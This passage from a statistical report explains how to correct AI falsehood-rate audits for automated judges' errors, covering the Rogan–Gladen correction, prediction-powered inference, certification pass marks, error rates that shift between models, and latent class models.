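But the data do not exclude a prevalence of zero. Toulis (2020), in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, notes that a false-positive rate of 1.5% would produce 50 positive results among 3,330 people even if nobody had been infected. At that rate, we would expect about six false positives among the 401 calibration samples. The chance of seeing two or fewer is about 6%, so the usual 5% standard does not rule this explanation out. Toulis compared every combination of prevalence and error rates with the data and found that any prevalence from 0% to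 2% was compatible with them. If the false-positive rate really was close to 0.5%, the range narrowed to 0.7% to 1.5%.

The same method gave a range of 13% to 17% for New York State, where far more people had been infected and false positives mattered less.

### Exact intervals

Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity*, developed an interval that does not rely on large samples. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the Santa Clara survey. Their method checks one possible prevalence at a time:

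1. Choose a candidate prevalence, such as 0%.
2. List the combinations of sensitivity, specificity and positive rate that fit this prevalence and that the data leave plausible.
3. For each combination, simulate the survey and the calibration trials many times, and record how often the simulated estimate is at least as far from the candidate as the real one, relative to its standard error.
4. Keep the candidate if at least one combination makes the real result unsurprising.

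The remaining candidates form the interval. It contains the true prevalence at least 95% of the time regardless of the sample sizes, apart from small simulation errors. Computing it takes about half a minute on an ordinary PC.

To compare this with quicker methods, Cai and colleagues simulated surveys with a true prevalence of 1.2%, a specificity of 99.6% and 371 known negatives. The delta method's 95% intervals contained the true value 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the simple bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data using the estimated rates, and 98% for the exact method. With 3,324 known negatives, coverage was close to or above 95% for all three. The quick methods are therefore good enough when the calibration set is large, but few auditors have thousands of known-true claims.

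The next table collects several 95% intervals for the survey, all without weighting for demographics.

| Method | Known negatives | Interval for prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method, adjusted to stay above zero (Cai and colleagues) | 371 | 0.2% to 3.5% |
| Bootstrap (Cai and colleagues) | 371 | 0% to 1.9% |
| Exact (Cai and colleagues) | 371 | 0% to 2.1% |
| All compatible combinations (Toulis) | 401 | 0% to 2% |
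| Simple Bayesian model (Gelman and Carpenter) | 401 | 0% to 1.8% |
| Exact (Cai and colleagues) | 3,324 | 0.7% to 1.9% |

The last row shows the effect of a ninefold increase in known negatives, without testing more residents. Its interval excludes zero, but the calculation treats all the calibration samples as if the test had one fixed specificity. The samples came from 13 separate studies, and Gelman and Carpenter report that the results varied more between studies than a fixed specificity would allow. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored these differences for illustration, and say that methods that allowed for them gave reasonably similar results.

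They also defend the test itself, arguing that some of the "known negative" samples dated from the pandemic and that most of the apparent false positives were probably people who had been infected. Similarly, some of the known-true claims in an auditor's calibration set may be false. If one of the four false alarms in the example were a correct flag, removing it would raise the corrected rate from 0.60% to 0.89%.

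### Bayesian correction

A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, called the prior, and updates it with the data to get the posterior. It can't produce a negative prevalence, because the prior gives impossible values no weight. The unknowns in Gelman and Carpenter's simple model are prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. Each has a uniform prior from 0 to 1, and the survey and calibration trials update all three together. The posterior interval for prevalence ran from 0% to 1.8%, and most of its width came from uncertainty about specificity.

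With the example audit's data, the same model would give an interval of roughly 0% to 1.4%, compared with an upper end of 1.8% from the delta method. The Bayesian interval is narrower partly because the model uses the cap on false alarms. A false-alarm rate well above 1.5% would have produced more than 75 flags.

Baxter (2020), in *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test*, analysed the same Santa Clara data and found a posterior with two peaks, one at zero. The delta method cannot represent this shape because it describes only the region around one estimate. After weighting for demographics, Baxter's 95% interval was 0.09% to 3.51%, while the delta method gave 1.74% to 3.88%.

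Baxter attributes the second peak to the small number of false positives in the calibration trials and to a false-positive rate close to the measured prevalence. The calculation also contributes, because it works out a posterior for prevalence at each possible false-positive rate and averages these using weights from the calibration trials alone. The trials give about a 6% chance that the false-positive rate is above 1.5%, and at such rates nearly all the posterior probability for prevalence is near zero. Gelman and Carpenter's model also uses the survey to estimate the false-positive rate, so it gives less weight to very high rates, which would have produced too many positives. Their posterior has only one peak but still includes zero, so the lack of evidence against zero is a more robust finding than the second peak.

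The result also depended on the prior. Baxter at first treated all false-positive rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then called this too conservative and tried a prior centred on 1%. With that prior, the second peak nearly disappeared and the lower end of the interval rose to 0.27%.

Gelman and Carpenter's second model let the error rates differ between studies and used 13 studies of specificity and 3 of sensitivity to estimate how much they vary. With a weak prior on that variation, the interval for prevalence ran from 0% to 16%, although only 1.5% of people had tested positive. Three studies were too few to rule out a very low sensitivity, and if the test missed most infections, prevalence could be high. A stronger prior, under which error rates usually differ only modestly between studies, narrowed the interval to 0.1% to 2.1%. In an earlier blog post, *Simple Bayesian analysis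 inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), Gelman had estimated 0.3% to 2.4%, compared with the Stanford team's 0.7% to 1.8%. He attributed most of the difference to possible variation between laboratories.

Gelman and Carpenter's answer depends heavily on the prior, but they argue that the alternatives make assumptions as well. Pooling all the studies, for instance, means assuming with certainty that error rates never vary. They don't claim that the infection rate was zero, and they accept that the data are also compatible with the Stanford team's conclusions. They think the data were too weak to settle the matter. The published paper, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, kept a weighted estimate of 2.8%, with a wider interval of 1.3% to 4.2%.

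The varying error rates are probably the most important part of this dispute for an auditor of AI systems, because an automated judge's false-alarm rate can also differ between systems, as it did in Godbole and Jia's data.

### Corrected rates for automated judges

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen estimator for automated judges, with intervals based on the three-part variance above. Before computing the interval, they add one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong one to each half of the calibration set, to avoid treating a short run of correct verdicts as proof that the judge never errs. They make a similar adjustment to the measured rate, shift the centre of the interval slightly and cut off anything below 0% or above 100%. For the example audit, this gives an interval of 0% to 1.7%.

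They tested the intervals by simulating the judge described earlier, with error rates of 10% on correct answers and 30% on incorrect ones. Each simulated evaluation had 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, and they ran 10,000 evaluations at each of 21 accuracy levels. The intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw score almost never did, except near the accuracy at which the judge's two kinds of error cancel.

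They also used real human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. They had GPT-4.1-mini estimate the win rates of six older models, and used a random tenth of the votes for calibration. The corrected intervals contained the win rate based on the remaining human votes in 95% to 99% of the trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which would be useless for a falsehood rate below 1%. These tests also provide little evidence about rare falsehoods, because the simulated accuracies went up in steps of five points.

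The share of false claims in the calibration set doesn't have to match the share in the audit, but the judge's error rates must be the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues simulated mismatched shares, and the estimator remained unbiased while several alternatives did not. The auditor in the example can therefore use 100 claims already known to be false, instead of drawing a random sample of nearly 17,000 claims to find that many.

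An auditor who can choose the mix should choose the one that gives the shortest interval. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten claims of each kind first, to get a rough idea of the two error rates, and dividing the remaining labels accordingly. In this report's notation, their rule for the ratio of known-false to known-true claims is

m₁ / m₀ ≈ [ p / (1 − p) ] × √[ (1 − Se) / (1 − Sp) ]

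For the example audit, the ratio is about 0.06, so about 472 of the 500 calibration labels would go to known-true claims and 28 to known-false claims. This split would lower the standard error from 0.62 to 0.58 points. The gain is small because 400 of the original 500 labels already went to known-true claims.

### When trusted labels alone do better

An auditor with 500 trusted labels could instead use them on 500 randomly chosen claims from the audit, without an automated judge. The standard error would be about 0.35 points, compared with 0.58 points for the corrected rate. If the auditor found three falsehoods, the expected number, the 95% interval would be about 0.1% to 1.7%. The upper end is no lower than with the judge, but the interval excludes zero because the auditor has found some falsehoods. With 14,000 trusted labels, the standard error would be 0.07 points if the auditor used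 them on random claims, compared with 0.23 points if they were used to measure specificity.

Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge has lower variance than human labels alone, assuming the judge can label an unlimited number of claims. A judge that is right 99% of the time on both true and false claims meets this condition only if the true rate is between about 1% and 99%. At a true rate of 0.6% and a sensitivity of 0.85, the judge's false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.35%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

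This comparison assumes that every calibration label costs as much as a label on an audited claim. Known-true claims may be much cheaper if the auditor can take them from reference works or reuse them across many audits. The savings are worthwhile only if the judge mislabels those claims as often as it mislabels the system's own true claims.

### A pass mark that allows for the judge's errors

A certifying body doesn't need the exact falsehood rate, only evidence that it is below a limit α. The conversion described earlier turns this into a limit on the measured rate, α′ = (1 − Sp) + α(Se + Sp − 1). But the body knows Se and Sp only from a calibration set, so *Noisy but Valid* lowers the pass mark further:

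c = α′ − 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/n + (1 − α)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + α² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ]

The system passes if its measured rate is below c. The factor 1.645 sets the risk of passing a system that is exactly at the limit to 5%. Less calibration data lowers c, so uncertainty about the judge makes it harder for the developer to pass rather than increasing the risk to the public.

When the limit is very low, so many compliant systems can fail that the test becomes impractical. Suppose the limit is 1% and the body has the example checker, 5,000 claims and the calibration set of 400 known-true and 100 known-false claims. A system exactly at the limit would have a measured rate of 1.84%, but the pass mark is 0.97%. Even a system that stated no falsehoods would have a measured rate of 1.00% because of the checker's false alarms, so it would pass only about half the time. A system with a true rate of 0.6%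 would pass about 15% of the time.

If the body knew the checker's error rates exactly, the pass mark would be 1.53%. A flawless system would then almost always pass, and the 0.6% system would pass about 55% of the time. *Noisy but Valid* calls the difference in performance between using known and estimated error rates the "Oracle Gap". The gap was clear even in the paper's main simulations, which used a 25% limit and 100 human labels for calibration. No practical method in the paper closed it, although a larger calibration set or reliable prior bounds on the checker's error rates would narrow it.

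The paper also compares its test with one that uses only the human labels. On toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, the judge-based test was better when the judge was good enough, but the judge has to be better as the system's failure rate falls. In the 1% example, the body could take 500 trusted labels on random claims and pass any system with at most one falsehood among them. A system exactly at the limit would then have a 4% chance of passing. A flawless system would always pass, and the 0.6% system would pass about 20% of the time, both higher rates than with the judge-based test. The paper warns that its approximations may lose accuracy when failures are rare, and suggests using exact methods then.

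### A checker that flags nothing

All these methods assume that the checker responds to falsehoods at least some of the time. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a system where this assumption did not hold. An AI agent took food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, and an automated quality gate passed or failed each conversation. In one batch, the gate passed all 100 conversations, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects.

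When the measured rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the defect rate is (Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1). For any useful checker, this is zero if specificity is perfect and negative otherwise.

The gate raised no alarms because the developers had set it to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. A language model also read the conversations, and it noted a suspected bug in 125 of the 220 in a larger collection, but the gate did not use these notes or the model's quality scores. For the defects that mattered, the gate's sensitivity was therefore zero. Its specificity was one because it raised no false alarms, so Se + Sp − 1 was zero.

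Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that flags nothing gives no information about the true rate unless independent human data are available. This holds when nobody has measured the gate's sensitivity. But if the checker in the example audit had flagged none of the 5,000 claims with a sensitivity of 0.85, the true falsehood rate would almost certainly be below about 0.07%. The auditor can test whether the sensitivity is really that high by giving the checker some claims known to be false, using the same software that records its verdicts in the audit.

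## Correcting the rate with a random sample of trusted labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses trusted labels to estimate how often a judge errs on true claims and on false ones. An auditor who labels a random sample of the system's own claims can instead estimate the error in the judge's overall rate directly. Suppose the checker in the example audit is an automated judge that flags 75 of 5,000 claims, or 1.5%. The auditor draws another 500 claims at random from the same system, runs the judge on them and gets a trusted label for each. According to the trusted labels, 3 of the 500 are false (0.6%). The judge flags those 3 plus 5 true claims (1.6%). Its rate on this sample is one percentage point too high, so the auditor subtracts one point from 1.5% and reports 0.5%.

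Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its name, usually shortened to PPI, and extended it to quantities such as regression coefficients. For a simple average, as Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, survey statisticians already knew it as the "difference estimator". The formula is

π̂ = p̂ + (1/m) Σ (Yⱼ − Ŷⱼ)

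where p̂ is the judge's rate on the large set and the sum runs over the m claims with trusted labels. Yⱼ is 1 if the trusted label says that claim j is false and 0 otherwise, and Ŷⱼ is the same for the judge's verdict.

The estimate is unbiased because the judge's rate, p, cancels out. The first term averages p. A random subsample has, on average, the same true rate and flag rate as the rest of the claims, so the second term averages π − p, and the two add up to π. This holds for any sensitivity and specificity, so the estimate is right on average even if the judge is strict on medicine and lenient on history, or makes errors that follow no pattern.

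The correction requires a random subsample, and an auditor can make the subsample non-random without noticing. If the reviewers can't settle some of the 500 claims and the auditor drops those, the rest are no longer a random sample, because hard claims are probably false more often than easy ones. Song and colleagues show with housing data that every method, including a plain average of the labels, gives biased results when whether a label is missing depends on its value. They also warn against "double-dipping", or using the same labels to train a predictor and to correct it. An auditor who rewrites the judge's instructions until it agrees with the 500 labels, and then uses those labels to measure the gap, will find a gap that is too small and report an interval that is too narrow.

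### How much weight to give the judge

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. In the example, each extra false alarm among the 500 labelled claims lowers the estimate by 0.2 percentage points, which is a third of the true rate. About one audit in ten would produce a negative estimate. Using the judge raises the standard error to about half a point, from 0.35 points with the 500 trusted labels alone.

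Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) dealt with this problem in *PPI++* by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

π̂ = Ȳ + λ (p̂ − p̂ₛ)

Ȳ is the trusted rate in the subsample, and p̂ₛ is the judge's rate there. If the judge flagged a larger share of the 500 claims than of the 5,000, the subsample probably contains a larger share of falsehoods than the full set, and the formula lowers the trusted rate a little to compensate. A weight of 1 gives the original PPI, and a weight of 0 gives the trusted rate alone. The term in brackets averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased at any weight fixed in advance.

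The table gives the standard errors for the example audit, calculated with the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026). The last column shows how many trusted labels would give an equally precise estimate without a judge.

| Method | Weight λ | Standard error | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI at full weight | 1 | 0.49 points | 240 |
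| Trusted labels alone | 0 | 0.35 points | 500 |
| PPI++ at the best weight | 0.31 | 0.30 points | 670 |

The best weight is close to a third because only about a third of the judge's flags are right. Song and colleagues give a general condition for full weight to beat the labels alone when the labelled share is small: the variance of the verdicts must be less than twice their covariance with the truth. When falsehoods are rare, this means more than half of the judge's flags must be correct. The example checker does not meet this condition at any true rate below about 1.2%.

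The weight has to be estimated from the data. With the counts above, the estimated best weight is 0.34, which gives a corrected rate of 0.57%. But this estimate depends on three falsehoods and eight flags, so another subsample could give a very different weight. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that its planning formulas matched simulations well except with fewer than 20 labelled cases. When the falsehood rate is near zero, falsehoods are much scarcer than labels, so a similar mismatch could well appear even with 500 labels.

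By the same paper's rule of thumb, the judge reduces the number of trusted labels needed by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in those labels that its verdicts explain. For the example checker, R² is 0.28. If its false-alarm rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, R² would be 0.71, the best weight would rise to 0.76 and the standard error would fall to 0.21 points. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the size of this reduction. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that a judge that accepts most answers can look accurate when most answers are correct, even if it distinguishes poorly between correct and incorrect ones. In the example audit, a judge that passed every claim would be right 99.4% of the time but would not reduce the number of labels needed.

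Running the judge on an unlimited number of claims would reduce the standard error at the best weight only from 0.30 to 0.29 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 labels.

### The efficient-influence-function version

Chen and colleagues get nearly the same answer with an estimator built from the efficient influence function, a formula that gives the smallest variance any well-behaved estimator can achieve with a given design. Their estimator replaces each verdict with the estimated chance that a claim with that verdict is false. In the example subsample, 3 of the 8 flagged claims were false and none of the 492 others were, so each flag counts as 0.375 of a falsehood and each pass as zero. The judge flagged 83 of all 5,500 claims, so the estimate is 83 × 0.375 / 5,500, or 0.57%. The estimator also adds the average error that remains on the labelled claims,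 but this is zero here because the two chances were calculated from those same claims.

When the judge can give only two verdicts, this method and PPI++ at its best weight are equivalent in large samples, but they differ when the judge gives a score. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that assigned one of three ratings, where the top rating corresponded to a true value much higher than its number. All the corrected estimates kept their coverage, but learning a separate value for each rating gave narrower intervals than multiplying the rating by a single weight. An auditor whose judge answers "true", "unsure" or "false" could also use the method, although very few labelled claims might fall in the last two groups.

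### When the labelled claims contain no errors

The usual interval assumes that the subsample shows all the variation that exists. Suppose the auditor has only 100 trusted labels. About a third of the time, the example checker would agree with all of them. The correction and its apparent standard error would then both be zero, and PPI at full weight would give the judge's 1.5% with an interval of 1.2% to 1.8%, far above the true rate of 0.6%. But a hundred agreements in a row are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 3%, which is high enough that every flag could be wrong.

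PPI++ fails in a different way, when the random sample contains no falsehoods. This happens in one in twenty random samples of 500 claims from the example audit. The estimated weight is then zero, and the method gives a rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty. Under an exact binomial limit, finding no falsehoods among 500 random claims is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

Intervals can also be too narrow when the sample contains only a few rare cases. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested such methods in *Pro-Active Inference* on 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With 2.5% of the transactions labelled, a random sample contained between five and six frauds on average. Intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.1% of the time, both for PPI and a plain random sample.

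Three other methods used a model to choose which transactions to label, favouring those it was unsure about. Their intervals contained the true rate only 63% to 82% of the time. Wu and colleagues suspect this happened because the model confidently missed some frauds. It gave 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%, so these were seldom included in the labelled sample. A sample without any of them gives a low estimate and makes it look precise. False claims that a judge confidently passes could cause the same problem in an audit.

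### Comparisons with Rogan–Gladen

Chen and colleagues proved that PPI at full weight has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when both use the same random subsample, unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ at its best weight has a lower variance still. With the 500 labels in the example audit, Rogan–Gladen would have a standard error of about 0.59 points, twice that of PPI++. One subsample in twenty would contain no falsehoods, and the auditor could not calculate the Rogan–Gladen estimate from it because estimating sensitivity requires false claims.

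Simulations to check the theory used data sets of 2,000 items, with 20, 100 or 200 labelled, and judges whose sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. The corrected methods' 90% intervals contained the true rate about 90% of the time, except Rogan–Gladen's, which were so wide that they contained it more often. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

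The results were similar for human votes from Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues estimated how often voters preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rival models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a random tenth of the votes as trusted labels. They repeated this over 1,000 random splits.

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++, efficient influence function, maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 points |
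| PPI at full weight | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

The comparison did not include estimates from the trusted labels alone. Each pair of models had only 41 to 49 labelled votes, but with a win rate near 50%, a standard 90% interval from that many votes is about 24 to 26 points wide. By this calculation, none of the corrections improved on using the trusted labels alone. The lowest true rate in the simulations was 10%, so there is no direct evidence about coverage near zero, which matters for audits of reliable systems. The ordering of the methods should still hold there if the labelled sample is large enough.

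Rogan–Gladen has the advantage when the trusted labels come from somewhere other than a random sample of the system's claims. The previous section's auditor, with 14,000 known-true claims and 100 known-false ones, would get a standard error of 0.23 points. Matching that with PPI++ would take about 860 random trusted labels. Using known-true claims therefore saves money only if each costs less than about a sixteenth as much as a fresh label. Reusing them across many models could bring the cost that low, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

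### Reusing a calibration set for another model

A judge's error rates often change with the system it is judging. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three language models judge whether code written by 35 AI agents fixed 250 reported software problems. The agents shared the same basic software but mostly ran on different models, and automated tests showed which fixes worked. Across agents, the median share of failed fixes that judges accepted was 66% for two judges and 40% for the third. On the same problems, the judges accepted failed fixes from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. They also accepted more of the capable agents' working fixes. Li found the same link between capability and wrongly accepted fixes among eight configurations of a different agent. This is an association, and the study tested code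 rather than factual claims, but stronger systems could plausibly also make factual errors that look more convincing.

The effect on an audit follows from the measured-rate equation. If the auditor applies the old model's error rates to a new model, the corrected rate is off by

[ π (Seₙₑᵥ − Seₒₗd) − (1 − π)(Spₙₑᵥ − Spₒₗd) ] / (Seₒₗd + Spₒₗd − 1)

If the new model follows the pattern in Li's data, the judge has lower sensitivity and higher specificity on that model's output. Both changes make the corrected rate too low, so the new model looks more accurate than it is. Suppose its true rate is 0.6%. A fall in sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.60 would lower the corrected rate to 0.42%, while a fall in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% would lower it to 0.01%. The change in false alarms causes a much larger error, and Godbole and Jia's data included much larger differences between systems.

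Li tested the effect of reusing error rates on 20 pairs of related agent versions. Raw verdicts from the three judges misstated the difference within a pair by 3.8 percentage points on average. Correcting the newer version with error rates from the older one increased the average error to 19.5 points. These judges distinguished poorly between good and bad fixes, so the formula divided any mismatch in error rates by a small number. Dividing by a small number also magnifies sampling noise, which would cause some extra error even if a judge's error rates were the same for every agent. Li was able to separate the two effects on another dataset, 1,106 expert-labelled runs by web-browsing agents. Reusing error rates raised the average error by 55%, from 4.3 to 6.7 points, whereas in simulations of the same task where judges had the same error rates for every agent, it lowered the error by 15% on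 average.

James Fiedler compares reuse with relabelling in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

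| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels reused for Gemma | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels, twice as many in total | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels, same total as with reuse | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

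Reusing Qwen's labels gave a confident answer in the wrong direction in both subjects, which was worse than no correction. This happened because the judge, Mistral Large, rejected correct answers from the two models at different rates. In biology, it rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only about 1% of Qwen's. In mathematics, it rejected 11% and 5%. The judge's errors depended on the topic as well as the model, so even a calibration set from the right model could mislead if it covered the wrong subjects.

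PPI++ with separate labels did best, although it overstated Gemma's lead in biology and its interval did not contain the true value. Because the judge was so weak, PPI++ gave it little weight, at least for Gemma, so much of the error probably came from which questions happened to be in the labelled third.

Reusing labels with PPI++ does not avoid the problem either. Fiedler shows that if the labels come from another model, the only weight that gives an unbiased estimate is 1/(Se + Sp − 1), and that with this weight the formula becomes Rogan–Gladen. Any method that shares calibration has to divide by Se + Sp − 1, which enlarges any mismatch.

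Fiedler recommends comparing Se + Sp − 1 between models before using one model's calibration labels for another. This check is useful but can miss problems. In mathematics, the difference was compatible with zero, yet reusing the labels still gave misleading results. When the falsehood rate is near zero, it is more important to compare false-alarm rates, but small samples make that comparison too imprecise. With 500 random labels per model and about five false alarms in each set, the standard error of the difference in false-alarm rates is 0.6 percentage points, as large as the true falsehood rate.

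Using a shared calibration set makes the comparison between two models more precise, but using separate labels for each model protects against differences in the judge's error rates. Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that a new model has halved the falsehood rate from 0.6% to 0.3%. With 50,000 judged claims per model and a shared calibration set, the standard error of the difference is about 0.09 percentage points, small enough to detect the improvement. But if the judge's false-alarm rates for the two models differ by a quarter of a percentage point, that difference could hide the improvement or make it look twice as large. With separate labels and PPI++, the auditor would need about 7,000 trusted labels per model for similar precision, and the result would not depend on the judge having the same error rates for both models.

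### When the trusted labels are wrong

Relabelling for each model removes the judge's errors but not the reviewers'. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) states that a randomised audit needs valid human labels but not a correct model of the judge. PPI, PPI++ and the efficient-influence-function estimator all estimate the average trusted label, which is the rate the reviewers would report, mistakes included, if they checked every claim.

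Suppose the reviewers catch 95% of false claims and wrongly flag 0.5% of true ones, which would make them considerably better than the example checker. If the true rate is 0.6%, they would report 0.57% + 0.50%, or 1.07%. The error rates assumed here would be respectable for human reviewers. In the web-browsing data that Li used, two experts agreed on only 89.3% of the 84 runs they both labelled, so at least 5% of their labels were wrong if every run had one right answer.

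The correction can make an accurate rate less accurate. When a judge flags a real falsehood that the reviewers missed, the formula treats the flag as a false alarm and subtracts it. If OpenAI was right that its GPT-5 grader found more real errors than its human reviewers, using those reviewers' first verdicts as trusted labels would have removed some real falsehoods from the model's measured rate.

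## Estimating checkers' errors when no verdict can be taken as the truth

Reviewers' labels contain errors too, so an auditor may want a method that treats nobody's verdicts as the truth. A latent class model assumes that every claim has a hidden ("latent") status, either true or false, and that several fallible checkers have each given a verdict on it. The auditor counts how often each combination of verdicts occurs and uses these counts to estimate the falsehood rate and each checker's sensitivity and specificity. Disputed claims do not fit the model, since they have no single right verdict.

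The method relies on checkers making their mistakes independently. Two such checkers will rarely both flag a true claim but will often both flag a false one, so claims with several flags are mostly false.

### Why two checkers are not enough

Each checker has an unknown sensitivity and an unknown specificity, and the falsehood rate is unknown as well, so R checkers bring 2R + 1 unknowns. Their verdicts can form 2^R combinations. The shares of these combinations add up to 100%, which leaves 2^R − 1 of them free to vary. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compared the two counts for medical observers:

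| Checkers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Free pattern frequencies | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |

With two checkers, five unknowns have to come from three numbers, so very different explanations can fit equally well. The section on agreement scores described two pairs of checkers with identical tables of verdicts, although 0.6% of the claims were false for one pair and 5.1% for the other. A third checker of the same quality separates the two explanations:

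| Checkers who flag the claim | 0.6% false, Se 0.85, Sp 0.99 | 5.1% false, Se 0.295, Sp 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 18.4 | 6.5 |
| Two | 11.2 | 46.9 |
| One | 147.9 | 112.2 |
| None | 4,822.5 | 4,834.4 |

With three independent checkers, the true rate follows from the verdicts alone. Let c₁₂ be the covariance between the verdicts of checkers 1 and 2, meaning the share of claims that both flag minus the share that both would flag by chance. Let t be the three-way equivalent, the average of (v₁ − p₁)(v₂ − p₂)(v₃ − p₃), where v is 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, and p is the checker's flag rate. Then

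t² / (c₁₂ c₁₃ c₂₃) = (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π))

The checkers' error rates cancel out of the equation. Its left side is about 164 for the first set of checkers in the table, which gives a true rate of 0.6%. For the second set, it is about 17, which gives 5.1%.

The equation also has a mirror-image solution, in which 99.4% of the claims are false and the checkers are nearly always wrong. To exclude it, the auditor has to assume that checkers flag false claims more often than true ones (Se + Sp > 1). *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which models repeated verdicts from a single language model, notes that a majority vote needs the stronger assumption that the model is usually right on both true and false items. One small model in the paper's tests accepted 79% of wrong answers and about 88% of right ones. It met the weaker condition, but a majority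 vote over its verdicts would have accepted most wrong answers.

### Dawid and Skene's alternating steps

The standard way to fit such a model comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were interested in patient records, and one of their datasets had five anaesthetists rating the same patients' fitness for surgery. The method looks for the error rates that would have made the observed verdicts most probable. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out the same steps for language models that label text. For true-or-false verdicts they are:

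1. Start from a guess, such as the majority vote on each claim, and calculate a falsehood rate and each checker's error rates as if the guess were right.
2. For each claim, calculate the probability w that it is false, given its verdicts: w = πA / (πA + (1 − π)B). Here A is the probability that a false claim would receive exactly these verdicts. Under independence, it is the product of Se for every checker who flagged the claim and 1 − Se for every checker who passed it. B is the same probability for a true claim, with 1 − Sp for a flag and Sp for a pass.
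3. Calculate the rates again, with each claim counting as w of a false claim and 1 − w of a true one. The new falsehood rate is the average of w. A checker's new sensitivity is the sum of w over the claims that checker flagged, divided by the sum over all claims.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For the first set of three checkers above, the majority vote gives a falsehood rate of 0.59% and a sensitivity of 0.87. Further rounds bring these to 0.60% and 0.85, so the majority vote was already nearly right. With these final estimates, a claim with three flags is almost certainly false, a claim with two flags has an 87% probability of being false, and a claim with one flag has a 1.2% probability. The model helps more when some checkers are much worse than others, because it gives the worse checkers' verdicts less weight.

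Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", but it can stop at a solution that is not the best one, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns. It is therefore sensible to try several starting guesses.

### Two checkers on two collections of claims

Two checkers' error rates can be estimated without knowing the true verdicts if both checkers judge two collections with different falsehood rates, each checker has the same error rates on both collections, and the checkers' errors are independent given whether a statement is false. Hui and Walter (1980) showed this for medical tests in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. The two checkers' verdicts can combine in four ways, and the four frequencies must sum to one, so each collection supplies three independent frequencies. The two collections together supply six, which matches the number of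 unknowns, namely each checker's sensitivity and specificity and each collection's falsehood rate.

Their example was two skin tests for tuberculosis, Mantoux and Tine. The data came from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 at a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group were infected. By their estimates, Mantoux had a false-positive rate of 0.7% and missed 3.4% of infections, while Tine had a false-positive rate of 1.6% and missed 3.1%. An earlier study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis had found similar miss rates, 3.0% and 3.3%.

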